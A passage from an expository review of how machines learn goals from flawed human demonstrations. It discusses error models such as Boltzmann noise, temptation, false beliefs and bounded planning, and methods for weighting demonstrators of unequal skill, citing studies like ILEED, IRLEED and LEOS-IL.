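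They also find that causes rarely overlap within a trajectory, especially unfamiliarity and misunderstanding, and take this as a sign that the causes are distinct. This is weak evidence without a comparison with the overlap expected by chance. If two causes each affected one trajectory in five, independently, only 4 per cent of trajectories would contain both.

The trouble is probably concentrated in certain puzzles. Kim, Lee and Kim ranked the puzzles by how often people's actions led into the same states, and the lowest-ranked ones mostly involved filling in large patterns or handling many objects. They attribute this to missing functions, and repetitive painting fits that explanation. But people's actions also diverge when a puzzle allows many good strategies. When people share few states, the algorithm has few end points to measure between, so its counts are least reliable for the puzzles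 where the interface seems to matter most.

### When the outcome misleads

The test for misunderstanding relies entirely on the final answer, so the algorithm can't detect when someone had the right intention but carried it out badly. The solver who cropped the wrong rectangle may have understood the rule and misjudged which rectangle was smallest. Someone who solves a whole puzzle and then paints one wrong cell gets the same label as someone who never understood the rule.

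Checking only the end result can also miss confusion that a person recovers from. In the zigzag puzzle, Kim, Lee and Kim interpret loops, such as a paste followed by an undo, as signs that the solver was lost. An earlier version of their algorithm searched for these loops, but the version that produced the counts checks only the final grid. Neither choice is clearly right, because people also undo things after a stray click or to try out an idea.

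Success can be just as misleading. In *R³*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to direct a simulated robot that pushes coloured blocks around a table. In the demonstrations, the model Gemini 3 Flash stood in for a human expert. It looked at the table and issued short instructions, which a separate policy tried to carry out. One task was to leave a chosen block in place and clear the others away from it. At the sixth step, the expert told the robot to move the blue cube. The robot accidentally pushed the blue moon instead, which completed the task.

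The recording therefore counts as a success. Wu and colleagues used only successful trajectories for the reinforcement learning stage, so this one would pass their filter. Their learner copies the expert's instructions, so it would learn an instruction that the robot hadn't followed. If it copied the movements instead, it would learn a push that the expert never asked for.

In another of their recordings, the robot moved the blue moon instead of the red one, and the expert's next instruction corrected the error. The correction makes the slip easy to spot. A recording stops after an accidental success, so it contains no correction. A single case with a machine as the expert can't show how often people succeed by accident. But the slip is visible only because the log records each instruction with the movement that followed, and most recordings of people include only the movement.

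One can also ask people what caused their errors. In *TEC*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had 46 people answer 58 factual questions by searching the web while a browser extension recorded the pages, clicks and mouse movements. After each wrong answer, the person watched a replay of their session, then chose a diagnosis of the error and a plan for the next attempt. The dataset contains 5,370 attempts and 2,946 of these reflections.

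One question was who first sang "Smoke Gets in Your Eyes". A participant answered Gertrude Niesen and attributed the mistake to misreading the question. After searching more deeply, the participant found Tamara Drasin, who had sung it on Broadway in 1933. Others reported a format error, which suggests that they had found the right answer but entered it in the wrong form. A test based only on the final answer would label both errors as misunderstandings.

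Self-reports also have weaknesses. Of the people who diagnosed a format error, 57 per cent planned to correct the format, whereas those who blamed their searching were divided between searching better and reading more closely. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the diagnoses were genuine. But people entered the diagnosis and the plan on the same form, so they may have chosen a plan to match the diagnosis they had already picked. The evidence would be stronger if people who acted on their diagnosis recovered more often than people who ignored it. People also knew they had been wrong when they filled in the form, and hindsight may have affected what they remembered.

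Even so, the reports contain information that no processing could recover from the puzzle logs. They cover some detours as well as errors, because people who found the right answer also noted which paths had been unhelpful.

### Detours in robot demonstrations

The mix of causes depends on the task. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used tasks that are hard to misunderstand, such as lifting a cube or putting a can in a bin. The controls were the difficult part. Six people steered simulated robot arms with their smartphones while watching a video stream, and some were thousands of miles from the server. Two of the six were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced.

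On the can task, the experienced pair took 143 time steps on average, the adequate pair 181 and the inexperienced pair 304. Mandlekar and colleagues use length as a rough measure of quality. Length does separate the groups, but it can't show whether a demonstration was long because of a missed grasp or a careful approach. Automatic scores for data quality have the same problem.

The researchers also wanted to know whether people's faults resemble a machine's. For comparison, they trained a reinforcement learning agent, saved copies of it at different stages and recorded what each copy did, good or bad. They then tried several learning methods on both kinds of data. One of them, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), uses a signal for task success to favour the better recorded actions. These are the success rates on the can task:

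| Training data | Behaviour cloning | Behaviour cloning with memory | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained agents | 64.7% | 68.7% | 75.3% |
| Six people | 86.0% | 100% | 62.7% |

BCQ did best on the machine-generated data and worst of the three methods on the human data. The two datasets differ in more than their source, since most of the saved agents never completed the task. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a method that does well on simulated mistakes will cope with human ones.

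Memory helped most when several people had supplied the data. On a harder task, fitting a square nut over a peg, it raised the success rate from 78.7 to 84.0 per cent with one proficient operator's recordings, and from 52.7 to 78.0 per cent with recordings from all six operators. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people's actions depend on what they have just tried and the device in their hand, as well as on what they can currently see. A learner can better interpret a second grasp at a can if it has a record of the first one failing.

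They also built a set in which the cause of failure was known. For each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded a good attempt and a deliberately bad one, in which the can ended up outside the robot's workspace. BCQ succeeded in only 44.7 per cent of trials after training on this set, although it received a signal marking which attempts had worked. The best method succeeded in 75.3 per cent. Behaviour cloning with memory succeeded almost every time when trained on 100 good recordings from a proficient operator, so discarding the bad half beforehand would probably have worked better than any method they tried on the mixed set.

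On the nut task, Mandlekar and colleagues added 100 clumsy demonstrations from the inexperienced pair to 100 from the experienced pair. Plain behaviour cloning fell from 58.7 to 46.7 per cent, but the version with memory improved from 66.0 to 73.3 per cent. The clumsy recordings evidently contained something useful, perhaps examples of recovering from a bad grasp, so labelling a detour is safer than deleting it.

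These recordings are old for the field, but researchers still rely on them. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) uses 900 of the six operators' demonstrations in one of its tests.

### Auditing a new dataset

The following checks need no new algorithm, and a small team could do them on a sample before training anything.

1. List what the interface can't do, then ask someone who knows it well to complete some of the tasks. Use the lengths of their attempts as the baseline. For the cropping puzzle that would be three actions, even though one would be ideal.
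2. Cut the recordings into stretches and measure how far each one exceeds the baseline. Report the share of actions as well as the share of stretches, because 9 per cent of one can be half of the other.
3. Put each person's attempts in order of date. Extra length that shrinks with practice is probably unfamiliarity. If it persists for everyone, suspect the interface or the baseline. If it persists for one person, it may be a habit or something they want, so leave it in until someone has asked them.
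4. For each failure in the sample, look at the same person's next attempt. A quick success with the same approach suggests a slip, and a change of approach suggests a misunderstanding. Where people are still available, show them a replay and ask.
5. Watch a random sample of successes and compare each movement with the instruction or sub-goal it was supposed to serve. Finding no accidental successes among 60 recordings still leaves room for a true rate of about 5 per cent.
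6. Repeat the sorting with a different threshold for the cuts. Where the cause of a stretch changes, label it "unknown", and keep the original recording.

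## Choosing a model of how the person errs

The tests on the puzzle recordings assigned each detour to a single cause, but a learner that has to infer a goal can rarely do that. It needs to work out how probable the recorded behaviour is under each explanation. This requires an error model, a rule that gives the probability of every action, including mistakes, for a person with a given goal. The same walk to the café is evidence for different goals under different error models.

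### What one detour is worth as evidence

Treat the walk as a choice between two complete routes. With the scores from the first section, the direct route totals −6. The park route totals −8 for someone who only wants to arrive and −5 for someone who likes the park. Under the Boltzmann model, the chance of choosing the park route depends only on the difference between the totals:

wants only to arrive: P(park route) = 1 / (1 + exp(2β))

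likes the park: P(park route) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β))

Suppose the learner starts with even odds between these two goals and then sees one detour.

| β | Chance of the detour if the person wants only to arrive | Chance if they like the park | Resulting belief that they like the park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 5 | below 0.001 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

A learner infers almost nothing from the recording if it assumes the walker is careless, but becomes nearly certain about the park if it assumes the walker is careful.

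A third explanation is that the person wants only to arrive but wrongly believes that roadworks have closed the direct street, and so takes the park route with probability 1. If the three explanations start out equally likely and β is 1, their posterior probabilities are 0.54 for the false belief, 0.40 for a liking for the park and 0.06 for a plain slip. The false belief is the most probable because it makes the park route certain, even though nobody has seen any roadworks. The result therefore depends heavily on the prior probabilities. If the learner gives the false belief a prior of 0.1 and splits the rest evenly between the other two, the posterior for the false belief falls to 0.21 and the posterior for the liking for the park rises to 0.68.

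Observing more walks doesn't necessarily help the learner identify the right explanation. If it started again from equal odds and saw ten identical detours, it would assign 96 per cent probability to the false-belief explanation, because a park-lover with β = 1 would be expected to take the direct route about one day in four. But a park-lover who never wavers, or anyone with a firm habit, would produce the same ten recordings.

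Suppose instead that the person takes the park route on three walks out of four. A fixed belief that the street is closed can't explain the fourth walk. The learner can now try to estimate v, the value of passing the park, by matching the observed odds of three to one:

β(v − 2) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

The recordings determine only the product of β and the park route's net advantage over the direct street. A park value of 3.1 with β = 1 fits exactly as well as a park value of 4.2 with β = 0.5, and another hundred recordings of the same walk would not separate them. But in a town where the park route is four steps longer, the direct street is better under the first value and the park route is better under the second. Watching the person there would distinguish the two, since they would take the park route about 29 per cent of the time in the first case and 52 per cent in the second.

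### Random noise

The Boltzmann model gives every slip some probability, so one odd move never rules out a goal. But *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that a person would need to know the value of each option perfectly to choose with exactly these probabilities. The Boltzmann walker knows the exact total for each route, yet still picks one at random, favoring the better one. The model doesn't describe someone who has never compared the two routes.

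*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) keeps the formula but replaces the single β with a separate rationality parameter for each feature of the task, because people pay attention to some features and overlook others. For example, a walker might think carefully about distance but not about traffic noise. If β for noise is low, the learner won't conclude from a walk along a busy road that the person enjoys traffic. If the robot then asks for a demonstration that concerns noise, the person will pay attention to noise, so the method interprets the extra demonstrations with different parameters.

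*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes a similar change for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a language model's responses help train the model. The paper makes β depend on the context and the particular response.

### Temptation and other systematic biases

Many human errors push in one direction. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, organise them with the Bellman equation, the standard rule for calculating how good a state is:

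V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γV(s′)], summed over the next states s′

V(s) is the value of being in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, r is the immediate reward, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. An ideal planner gets every part right, and changing one part at a time produces different biases.

| Part that changes | Behaviour that results |
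|---|---|
| Choice of the maximum | Random errors, as in the Boltzmann model |
| Probabilities P | Optimism, pessimism, or an exaggerated sense of control |
| Reward r | Losses weigh more heavily than gains, or the reverse |
| Adding up rewards over time | The best single moment counts, however short |
| Discount γ | Short-sightedness and changes of mind |

Evans and colleagues built a learner that accounts for people changing their minds. It assumes hyperbolic discounting, in which a person values a reward d steps away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, with a larger k meaning steeper discounting. This discounting explains why someone might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

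To see how this could produce the café detour, suppose there is a doughnut shop on the direct street, four blocks from home. Suppose also that the person values a doughnut at 10 and the café at 19, that k = 1, and that walking takes no effort. At the front door, the doughnut counts for 10/5 = 2 and the café for 19/7 ≈ 2.7, so the person sets off for the café. One block before the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts for 5 and the café for only 4.75, so the person goes into the shop.

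Evans and colleagues call someone who fails to foresee this naive. A sophisticated person foresees at the front door that they will end up with a doughnut if they take the direct street, and from there the doughnut is worth 2. The café is eight steps away by the park route and worth 19/9 ≈ 2.1, so this person takes the park route even though they don't care about the park. A learner whose model leaves out temptation would infer that the naive person prefers doughnuts and that the sophisticated person likes parks.

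Evans and colleagues compare many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise, and weight each by how well it explains the recorded choices. In one test, a figure went to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once, by a longer route. Their method assigned a probability of 0.59 to the figure preferring the café. A version without temptation in the model inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

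Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent said the figure preferred the café. With a reported margin of seven points, this is close to an even split and only weakly supports the learner's answer. The result does show that people don't simply count choices.

A person's history also changes how observers explain their walk. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. These people rated temptation as the best explanation, whereas people without that history more often suggested false beliefs or plain preferences. All these experiments use other people's inferences as the benchmark, but observers can agree with each other and still be wrong about someone's motives. Evans and colleagues list finding a better benchmark as a priority.

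### False beliefs and missing knowledge

A person can also plan well with the wrong idea of what their actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You’re Going?*, assume that people choose near-optimal actions for the world as they imagine it. Their learner keeps the Boltzmann formula but calculates each action's value from the consequences the person expects:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) = the average of r + γV(s′) over the next states s′ that the person expects

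The learner starts with tasks whose reward is given and searches for the person's beliefs that make the recorded actions most probable. It then holds those beliefs fixed while it infers the reward in a new task.

Inferring what a person believes their actions do requires more than one known task. With a single target, the belief that every action leads straight to it would explain any behaviour. Several targets rule this out, because the same action can't lead straight to all of them. If a person walking to a café avoids the direct street and passes a park instead, a useful known task would be an errand where the way round that street passes no park. If the person avoids the street on that errand too, a liking for parks can't be the reason.

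In a simulated grid, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to find the right reward for a demonstrator with false beliefs, but succeeded when it used a learned model of those beliefs. Learning the beliefs and reward together did better than random but much worse than learning the beliefs first and then the reward.

In the human test, twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. They crashed often and played as though gravity were weaker than it was. The learner inferred that their moves would have made sense in a slower version of the game. From this, it inferred where each player expected the craft to go next and chose the thruster that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less, and their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a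 seven-point scale.

The help also cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent. Reddy and colleagues compared it only with unassisted play, so slowing the game down might have helped too. Since the landing sites were known, the study shows that the learned beliefs were useful for assistance, but it does not show that they led to the right reward for a real person.

*Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes SENSEI, a system that identifies which piece of knowledge a person lacks. It starts from an expert's description of the task, written in a planning language with separate entries for the objects and for each action's conditions and effects. One neural network compares the person's actions with an expert's and marks the entries the person seems to have wrong. Another predicts what the person believes instead. The system then gives the person the correction.

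Hiranaka and colleagues trained SENSEI on simulated people who each had one of three kinds of gap: mistaking one object for another, ignoring a side effect, or lacking a skill. A missing skill produces a detour, because the simulated person has to work around it. They then tested SENSEI on people with up to three gaps and scored it by F1, which combines the share of real gaps found with the share of reported gaps that were real, and runs from 0 to 1. SENSEI scored 0.71 in a breakfast task, 0.73 in a cooking game and 0.56 in a planetary rover task.

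Twenty real users then played the cooking game with two instructions withheld from each, such as how to open a locked door. Players who couldn't open the door took a longer path around it. SENSEI identified about 90 per cent of the withheld instructions, but only 56 per cent of its corrections were needed. On average, users received 1.90 helpful tips per session and 1.64 about things they already knew. The overlap between their steps and the expert's rose from 0.74 on the first attempt to 0.84 on the second. No group retried the game without tips, so some of that gain may come from practice.

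SENSEI assumes the goal is known and treats every departure from the expert as a gap in knowledge. It would therefore suggest the direct street to someone who walks past the park for pleasure. Hiranaka and colleagues acknowledge that the system could penalise valid alternative strategies.

### Limited planning

People often start before they have worked out the whole plan. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model a person who thinks ahead for a while, carries out the most promising partial plan, and thinks again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. The amount of thinking is a random number of imagined states. While planning, the person chooses which state to consider next with this probability:

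P(consider s) ∝ exp(−[cost to reach s + estimated distance from s to the goal] / noise)

One model assumes that the randomness is in the person's planning and that they then carry out the plan faithfully. The learner keeps many guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every observed move, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move. It extends a guessed plan only when the person has reached its end, so it doesn't have to solve the whole task for each possible goal in advance.

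Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this in a maze with three coloured gems behind locked doors, where each key works once. In one recording, a figure picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem and opens the first door on the way to the blue one. It should have collected two other keys first, and it gets stuck, so the outcome doesn't reveal its goal. The learner still infers that the figure wanted the blue gem, because it passed up the red one and because opening that door was a reasonable first step for someone who hadn't planned further ahead.

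Eight people watched ten such recordings and judged which gem the figure wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the planning model's and at 0.51 with those of a Boltzmann learner. In one recording, the figure turned back for a key it had overlooked, and the Boltzmann learner kept favouring the wrong gem. That learner assumes action noise, under which undoing a move is a fairly likely slip whatever the goal.

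The planning model was better at resembling human judgement than at improving the final answer. After a quarter of each maze recording, it ranked the right goal first 74 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the Boltzmann learner. After three quarters, the planning model was still at 74 per cent and the Boltzmann learner had reached 80. The Boltzmann learner was also ahead at that stage in the other three tasks. However, it was given the states that the recordings would contain, which is an unrealistic advantage. Without this help, it performed at chance in the maze and needed far more computation. On mazes solved by five real people, the planning model scored 79 per cent.

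A person can also plan well for the wrong goal. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) adds mistaken goals to the model, where the person confuses the goal with a similar one, and mistaken actions, where they do something they hadn't planned. Someone who crops the wrong rectangle in a puzzle could have made either mistake.

Attention is another limit on planning. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on evidence that people plan with a simplified picture of a scene, and that attention and learned biases affect what that picture includes.

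### People who are trying to teach

All these models describe someone who is simply doing the task, but a person who knows that a machine is watching may do it differently. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that needs to know whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a person who is teaching takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

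Now the robot sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person was just walking, its belief that grass is forbidden rises from one half to two thirds. If it assumes the person was teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if that were allowed.

Treating a teacher as an ordinary walker is the safer mistake. Milli and Dragan prove this for any task in which person and robot share the same score:

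teacher read as a teacher ≥ teacher read literally ≥ walker read literally ≥ walker read as a teacher

A robot does best when it is right about whether the person is teaching. So when the person is not teaching, a robot that takes behaviour literally does at least as well as one that expects lessons. As long as teaching helps the literal robot, it does better still with a person who is teaching. Under that condition, a robot that wrongly expects lessons does at least as badly as one that fails to recognise them.

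They checked this with data from 60 people who moved through grids of coloured tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the person two points. In half the design, people were paid only for their own score, and in the other half they were told that someone else would learn from their moves and earn them a bonus. People who were teaching visited more of the safe colours and sometimes looped over the same safe tiles several times. Similar loops in the puzzle recordings looked like confusion.

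The literal robot did better than the robot that expects teaching when people were not trying to teach, as the proof predicts. It also did slightly better when people were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan found evidence that people differ in how much they teach, and this variation hurts the literal robot less. Estimating how much each person was teaching made no difference. Milli and Dragan also show that a model can predict people's actions more accurately and still lead to worse inferences about what those people want.

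Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, had more success with uncertainty about teaching, but with simulated people. In their example, a person points at a short screw and the robot has to work out which other screws count as short. A helpful teacher tends to pick the longest short screw, which almost gives away the cut-off. Another person picks any short screw at random. The robot keeps a joint belief over the cut-off θ and the teaching style φ, and updates both after each choice u in situation x:

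new belief(θ, φ) ∝ old belief(θ, φ) × P(u | x, θ, φ)

If the person points at a long screw and then at a tiny one, the robot considers it more likely that they are picking at random than teaching helpfully. Across 100,000 simulated users, this robot made fewer sorting errors than robots that assumed one style for everybody. When 90 per cent of users were helpful teachers and the robot had expected half, it still approached the performance of a robot that knew each user's style. However, every simulated user had one of the two styles the robot was considering, and real people may not.

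### Learning the errors from data

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. A learner that instead assumes the student is biased toward short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

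A learner cannot infer how a person errs from behaviour alone, because any behaviour fits any reward under some way of planning. For example, someone who walks perfectly looks exactly like someone who is trying to walk as badly as possible and failing completely. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the learner knows the reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

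They used a neural network to imitate the person's planning and tested it on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator in small grids. The score is the share of the best possible reward that a machine earned by planning with the inferred reward. Half the demonstrators made random errors, sometimes on top of a bias such as overconfidence or short-sightedness. The split matters more than the overall average:

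| Planner the learner uses | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann behaviour | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network that learns the planning, some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network that learns the planning, person assumed near-optimal | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
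| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimal behaviour | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning how demonstrators plan did better on average than either fixed assumption. However, the network was an imprecise planner. When demonstrators made no random errors, an exact calculation with a slightly wrong assumption did better than any of the networks, even for biased demonstrators. Shah and colleagues suggest that the network that assumes optimal behaviour did similarly well because a biased demonstrator who still reaches the best square has shown the learner where it is. Ignoring random noise was far more damaging, at least in these grids. The method that had no known rewards depended on its near-optimal starting point, and its score fell to 2.6 per cent without it.

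*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) avoids modelling errors. It assumes a fixed list of possible goals and some recordings for each. It uses imitation learning to train one policy per goal on these recordings, so the policies also learn any quirks in them. Given the start of a new trajectory, it picks the goal whose policy best predicts the moves so far.

Elhadad and colleagues illustrate GRAIL with a walker whose grocery shop lies to the north-east and whose workplace lies to the south-east. The walker always goes to the shop via a park to the north. If the walker sets off east, a method that assumes efficient routes can't tell the two goals apart, but GRAIL infers that the goal is the workplace. In a simulated version with two goals, GRAIL achieved a perfect F1 score after seeing 20 to 40 per cent of each walk, while a method based on optimal routes scored about 0.3 to 0.5.

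A perfect score is less surprising because the simulated walker never varied its habit. A harder test had six goals, a walker that made pointless turns, and only 30 per cent of the trajectory visible. In that test, the version of GRAIL that uses behaviour cloning scored 0.84 and the optimal-route method scored 0.57. When the walker took the shortest path, cloning scored slightly lower than the optimal-route method, at 0.79 against 0.87.

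GRAIL can infer the walker's destination without modelling why they like that route. It would not help choose a route in a town the walker had never visited, and it can't recognise a goal that isn't on its list.

### When errors reveal more than perfect behaviour

Errors can help a learner that models them correctly. Two people in the first section valued passing the park at half a point and at a point and a half, and their faultless walks were identical. If both make errors, choosing with β = 1, the first takes the park route on 18 per cent of walks and the second on 38 per cent, so a few dozen walks will usually reveal the difference.

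Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks, Boltzmann behaviour identifies the reward completely while perfect behaviour gives no information about it. They also tested several types of bias in small random tasks with 64 possible rewards. Every type except the one about losses and gains had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than perfect behaviour did.

In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, the worse planner also revealed more about its reward. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the reward, so a learner gained almost no information. A driver who planned three steps ahead also merged, unless speed mattered a lot, in which case the driver swerved off the road to overtake. This difference gave the learner about half of the information needed to identify the reward.

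Chan and colleagues gave the learner the correct error model, which nobody has for a real person. When they instead gave it the standard Boltzmann model for a demonstrator with some other bias, it often did worse than if it had ignored the demonstration. The learner often did much better than with the Boltzmann model when its error model had the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or correctly treated the person as short-sighted but used the wrong formula for it. These results all come from simulations, because a researcher who studies real people has no independent record of their true reward to check the answer against.

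### How to choose

The choice depends first on how the machine will use the inferred goal. If it only has to recognise which of several familiar goals someone is pursuing, it can learn their habits, as GRAIL does, without modelling why they make mistakes. It does need to model why if it will correct those mistakes or act for the person in a new setting.

For those uses, it makes sense to start with a few explanations of the person's errors that would lead the machine to act in different ways, and to allow some random noise in each. Simulations by Shah and colleagues suggest that leaving out noise is the most harmful omission. After that, choosing the right kind of error matters more than modeling it precisely. Interviewing the person or replaying the recording can suggest which kinds are plausible before anyone fits a parameter.

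A new situation in which the remaining explanations disagree is more useful for choosing between them than a better fit to the recordings. The two park values fitted equally well, and Milli and Dragan's results show that even a real gain in prediction may not help. The machine can sometimes create such a situation easily. After the single detour with β = 1, the probability of the false belief was 0.54 and that of the liking for the park was 0.40. Suppose the machine then tells the person that the direct street is open, and they believe it. If they take the park route again the next day, the probability that they like the park rises to 0.80. If they go direct, the probability that they had a false belief about the street rises to 0.74.

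Until it has such evidence, the learner can keep all the explanations with their probabilities, as Losey and O'Malley's robot does, instead of acting on the most probable one. This still requires a formula for each kind of error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) removes that requirement. The learner is given an upper limit ε on the demonstrator's suboptimality and keeps every reward under which the demonstration stays within that limit. For the café walk, the suboptimality is 2 − v, or zero if the park is worth more than 2. With a limit of 1, the park must be worth at least 1 point. The learner can then take a park route that adds one step without making this person worse off, but it should ask before adding two.

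## Weighing demonstrators of unequal skill

Recordings of a task usually come from several people of unequal skill. If the more skilled people were identified, a learner could give their recordings more weight. Mandlekar and colleagues knew which of their six robot operators were good, but a team that collects demonstrations from hundreds of strangers may know only which recordings came from the same person.

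A learner can sometimes estimate skill just from knowing who made each recording. Suppose two people pass through the same four-way choice of directions equally often. One goes east 85 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, and both spread their remaining choices evenly. A learner that imitates the pooled recordings will go east 62.5 per cent of the time. If it keeps the two people's recordings separate, it can guess that east is the right way, that both are trying to go east, and that the first person is better at it.

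### Skill as freedom from random error

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, turned this guess into a method called ILEED. It assumes that there is one good policy π, which person i follows a fraction ρ_i of the time, choosing at random otherwise:

P(a | s, person i) = ρ_i π(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i) / (number of actions)

At the junction, a demonstrator with a skill of 0.8 goes east 85 per cent of the time, and one with a skill of 0.2 does so 40 per cent of the time. ILEED searches for the policy and the skills that together make the recordings most probable. If every skill is fixed at 1, it becomes ordinary behaviour cloning. For continuous movements, such as those of a robot arm, lower skill means a wider spread around the good movement.

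The learner can confuse low skill with a variable policy. If everybody goes east 85 per cent of the time, they may be imperfectly following a policy that always goes east, or perfectly following one that goes east 85 per cent of the time. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the learner can distinguish these cases if it is given the abilities each state requires, and if the same abilities matter in enough different states. Lowering the estimate of someone's skill at one junction then changes the model's predictions at others, which can be checked against the recordings. In practice ILEED has to learn which abilities matter from the same recordings, so the proof doesn't guarantee success.

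ILEED can also estimate a different skill level for the same person in different states. In a simulated task with three parts, three demonstrators were each expert at one part and chose almost entirely at random in the others. The best of them scored 0.44 out of 1, while ILEED scored 0.70 by combining their strengths. When all three were expert at every part, ILEED scored 0.89, slightly below their 0.94.

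Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on human play, using chess endgames from a database of about 10 million online games. They divided the players into five groups by rating, without giving ILEED the ratings. Its skill estimates put the groups in the right order, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening by luck, although the top two were almost tied. Each group pooled a fifth of the players, so the result is only weak evidence that ILEED could rate one person from a few games.

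They also used the six robot operators' recordings of fitting a square nut over a peg. These are the success rates, with the three mixtures of two pairs averaged:

| Operators in the training data | Behaviour cloning with memory | ILEED | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced pair | 39.3% | 46.7% | 7.4 |
| Adequate pair | 45.3% | 53.3% | 8.0 |
| Experienced pair | 66.0% | 72.7% | 6.7 |
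| Two pairs mixed | 67.5% | 71.3% | 3.8 |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0 |

ILEED helped most when the operators were of similar skill and not at all when the data included all six. If it helped by telling good operators from bad ones, it should have helped most when the data contained both. Something other than weighing people by skill may therefore explain much of the gain, though each figure averages only three training runs, so the pattern could be partly noise.

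A more basic problem is that ILEED measures consistency. Suppose there are only two directions, and one person takes the correct one 90 per cent of the time while another always takes the wrong one. If ILEED assumes that the correct direction is the good policy, the first person has a skill of 0.8 and the second must be choosing at random, which makes an unbroken run of wrong turns very improbable. If it assumes that the wrong direction is the good policy, the second person has perfect skill and the first must be choosing at random. Random choice fits the first person's behaviour poorly too, but better than it fits the second's. With equal numbers of recordings, ILEED would therefore identify the person who is always wrong as the expert.

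### Allowing for people who want the wrong thing

Someone who always takes the wrong turn may be pursuing a slightly different reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, allow for this in a successor called IRLEED. It infers a shared reward R and gives each person a deviation E_i from it, as well as a rationality parameter β_i:

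P(a | s, person i) ∝ exp(β_i × value of a under R + E_i)

The learner adjusts the shared reward to match people's behavior, weighting each person in proportion to their β. It lowers a person's β if the model predicts that they would earn more than they actually did, measured by the reward they seem to be pursuing.

The recordings determine only the sum of R and E_i. Suppose three people behave as though passing the park were worth 3, 3 and 0 points. The true value could be 3, with one person mistaken, or 0, with two mistaken. IRLEED penalises large deviations to stop the model from explaining each person's behaviour with a private reward. A squared penalty on its own would favour a shared value of 2, which matches none of the three. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is not the only solution and that they cannot guarantee recovering it. The method also treats every deviation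 as a fault, although the third person may just not care for parks.

In a simulated grid, IRLEED's policies did 30.3 per cent better on average than those of a standard method that treated all demonstrators alike. Its test with human data used the game Space Invaders. Recordings of human players were nearly useless alone, giving a score of 123, while a simulated expert's recordings gave 768 and the two sets together gave 910. The same algorithm without the estimates of skill and deviation scored about 755 whether or not it had the human recordings. IRLEED's gain from adding them is encouraging, but the human recordings also differed from the simulator in colours and frame rate, so IRLEED may have been compensating for those differences and not for the players' mistakes.

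### Sorting good behaviour from bad

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, describe LEOS-IL, a method in which bad behaviour can follow any pattern, including the same wrong turn every time. They assume one pattern of good behaviour and one of bad behaviour, which everybody mixes in different proportions:

rate at which person i shows a state–action pair = α_i × (rate in good behaviour) + (1 − α_i) × (rate in bad behaviour)

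Here α_i is the person's skill. Take two people with skills of 0.8 and 0.2, and an action that makes up 80 per cent of good behaviour and 20 per cent of bad behaviour. They show it at these rates:

first person: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

second person: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

The learner starts with only the 0.68 and the 0.32 and has to infer the skills and the two patterns from them. LEOS-IL does this in rounds.

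1. It guesses each person's skill at random, between 0.1 and 0.9.
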